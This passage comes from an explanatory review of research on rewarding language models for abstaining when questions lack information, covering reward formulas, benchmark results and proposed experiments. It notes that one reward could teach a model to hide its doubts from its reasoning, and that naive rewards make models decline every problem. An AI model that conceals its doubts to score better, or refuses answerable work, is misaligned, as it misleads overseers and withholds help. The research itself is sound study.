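Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, noticed that models often identify missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carry on. Their reward penalises what comes afterwards:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × share of the reasoning after the gap is first noted

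Suppose a model writes 20 sentences of reasoning, mentions the gap in the fifth, and abstains at the end. Three quarters of its reasoning comes after the fifth sentence, so the response scores 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If the model had abstained after six sentences, the response would have scored 0.92.

Under this formula, a model that notes the gap in the fifth sentence but answers anyway earns 0.125, while a model that gives the same wrong answer without noting the gap earns 0.5 because the penalty does not apply. This could in principle teach a model to leave its doubts out of its reasoning. The published results show no sign of this, since the 4-billion-parameter models still noted gaps at about the same point as before.

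Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models on AbstentionBench questions and on school mathematics problems with one variable removed, about 60% of them unanswerable. They tested the models on other questions from the same sources. The table shows average results on AbstentionBench for the 4-billion-parameter models, with subjective and false-premise questions listed separately.

| | Abstained, subjective or false premise | Abstained, other reasons | Correct, subjective or false-premise sets | Correct, other sets |
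|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Reward for right replies only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Shorter-reasoning reward | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |

The last two columns cover answerable questions. The simpler reward increased abstention more for both groups of reasons, but models trained with the new reward kept their accuracy on answerable questions and wrote 44% less reasoning on average across all the tests.

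Accuracy was less stable on school mathematics. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 95% of the answerable problems and abstained on 77% of the unanswerable ones. By step 200, further training had lowered these figures to 76% and 73%.

Every prompt in the main tests warned that the task might lack information. The results therefore show how well the models detect gaps after such a warning. The training data included every kind of gap in the tests, so the experiment does not measure transfer to new kinds.

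### Learning to stop without unanswerable questions

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only ordinary mathematics problems. Their method, GracefulRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a value c between 0 and 1 for declining.

Using these points directly can go badly wrong. If a model solves 10% of the problems at first and c is 0.4, attempting a problem earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns 0.4. The model soon declines everything, and because it no longer attempts any problems, it never gets better at solving them. Arora and colleagues observed this collapse with standard methods. GracefulRL instead maximises, for each problem:

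(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

If the model always declines, its chance of a right answer is zero and the first term falls to minus infinity. This term therefore keeps pushing the model to attempt the problem.

One model learned five levels of caution, each linked to a sentence in the prompt. The sentence for the most cautious level was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the least cautious level and 8.9% at the most cautious. The share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

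Arora and colleagues then tested the model on AbstentionBench, which covers many subjects besides mathematics. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The average F1 score rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. They see hints of generalisation in these results.

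The baseline for that comparison is high, however. In their sample, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable. A model that abstained on everything would be justified 44.7% of the time and would miss nothing, so its score would be:

2 × 0.447 × 1 ÷ (0.447 + 1) = 0.62

The published figures are averages over datasets, so the comparison is approximate, but the most cautious setting scored only slightly better than a model that never answers. The effect of caution also varied across datasets. More than half of the subsets concern missing context, so the average is weak evidence about the other five reasons for abstaining.

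The model's reasoning suggests that it had learned to decline problems it was likely to get wrong. When it declined, it wrote that it had run out of time, could not recall a technique, or had found a contradiction in its own work. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it also declines questions that have an answer but are too hard for it. That is useful in a contest, but the arithmetic for file (d) is easy, so this habit would not make a model stop after dividing 320 by 400.

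Their Minesweeper experiment is closer to inferring something hidden. The model had to work out where six mines lay from the numbers on the board, and it could avoid an error by playing safe until its turns ran out. With c at 0.5, it solved 77.4% of boards and hit a mine or made an invalid move on 6.0%. When trained without a reward for playing safe, it solved 67.4% and made one of these errors on 17.0%. But the model was told that there were six mines. The equivalent in the customer survey would be telling the model that 600 customers are missing and asking it to be careful.

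### What the models may have learned

A model that abstains more after training on deletions may have learned to recognise deletions, to check whether it has enough information, or to say "I don't know" more readily. The refusal rates without a penalty in *Abstain-R1* and GracefulRL's small margin over constant abstention both suggest the third explanation.

There is also evidence that training makes models better at recognising deletions. Before adding their Judge-Then-Solve format, Gu and colleagues gave two models ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with a missing premise. Both models then recognised more of the gaps while reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised 77.8% of them, and its abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. The DeepSeek model recognised 64.7%, and its abstention rate rose from 18.6% to 52.7%. A greater readiness to refuse would not by itself explain the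 increase in recognition. However, the test questions had the same kind of gap as the training questions.

The evidence for a general habit of checking is weaker. The nine-point improvement on Abstain-QA is consistent with such a habit, but the Tülu results show that abstention can improve for most of the reasons to abstain and still get worse when the reason is missing context.

A researcher could use the customer survey to tell the three possibilities apart. They would train a model on files with deleted columns and blank cells, then test it on new files, including a complete payroll.

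| What the model learned | Files (a) and (b) | File (d) | Complete payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recognise deletions | Abstains more | No change | No change |
| To ask how the data came to exist | Abstains more | Abstains more | No change |
| To say "I don't know" readily | Abstains more | Abstains more | Abstains more |

No one has tested any of these training methods this way. A mixture of the first and third rows seems most likely on the existing evidence.

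### Why hidden selection is harder to train on

None of the methods trained models on selection bias or confounding. Some training did involve conflicting information. SUM includes problems with impossible conditions, and *Abstain-R1* counts internal contradictions as a reason to abstain, but a reader can find these conflicts in the problem itself.

The following argument is this reference's own. When someone deletes a condition from a mathematics problem, the right reply depends only on the remaining text, so a model can learn from a reward to tell damaged problems from intact ones. But when the selection is hidden, two identical files can require different replies, as the files from firms A and B do.

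Suppose a developer trains a model on many files like (d), and in a share s of them the missing customers make the plain figure wrong. Under the *Abstain-R1* rewards, leaving aside points for format and assuming that the model explains its refusals correctly, the average rewards are:

answering: 1 − s

abstaining: s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

Abstaining earns more when s is above two thirds. The model cannot tell which of the identical files are affected, so it can at best learn how common the problem is for each kind of data. It might learn to abstain on customer surveys and answer questions about payrolls, either because it knows how such data arise or because it reacts to the word "survey", like the reaction to "never" in SQuAD 2.0. To find out which, a developer would have to test the model on kinds of data that were not in its training, for example on hospital admissions after training on surveys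 and loan records.

A different reward would avoid part of the problem. The reply "80% of the 400 customers in this file are satisfied, but how many did the firm invite?" is correct for every firm that could have produced file (d). *Abstain-R1* already rewards a model for naming what is missing. Applying that idea here would mean rewarding the question about invitations even when the file turns out to be complete, a case in which the current rule would treat a refusal as an error.
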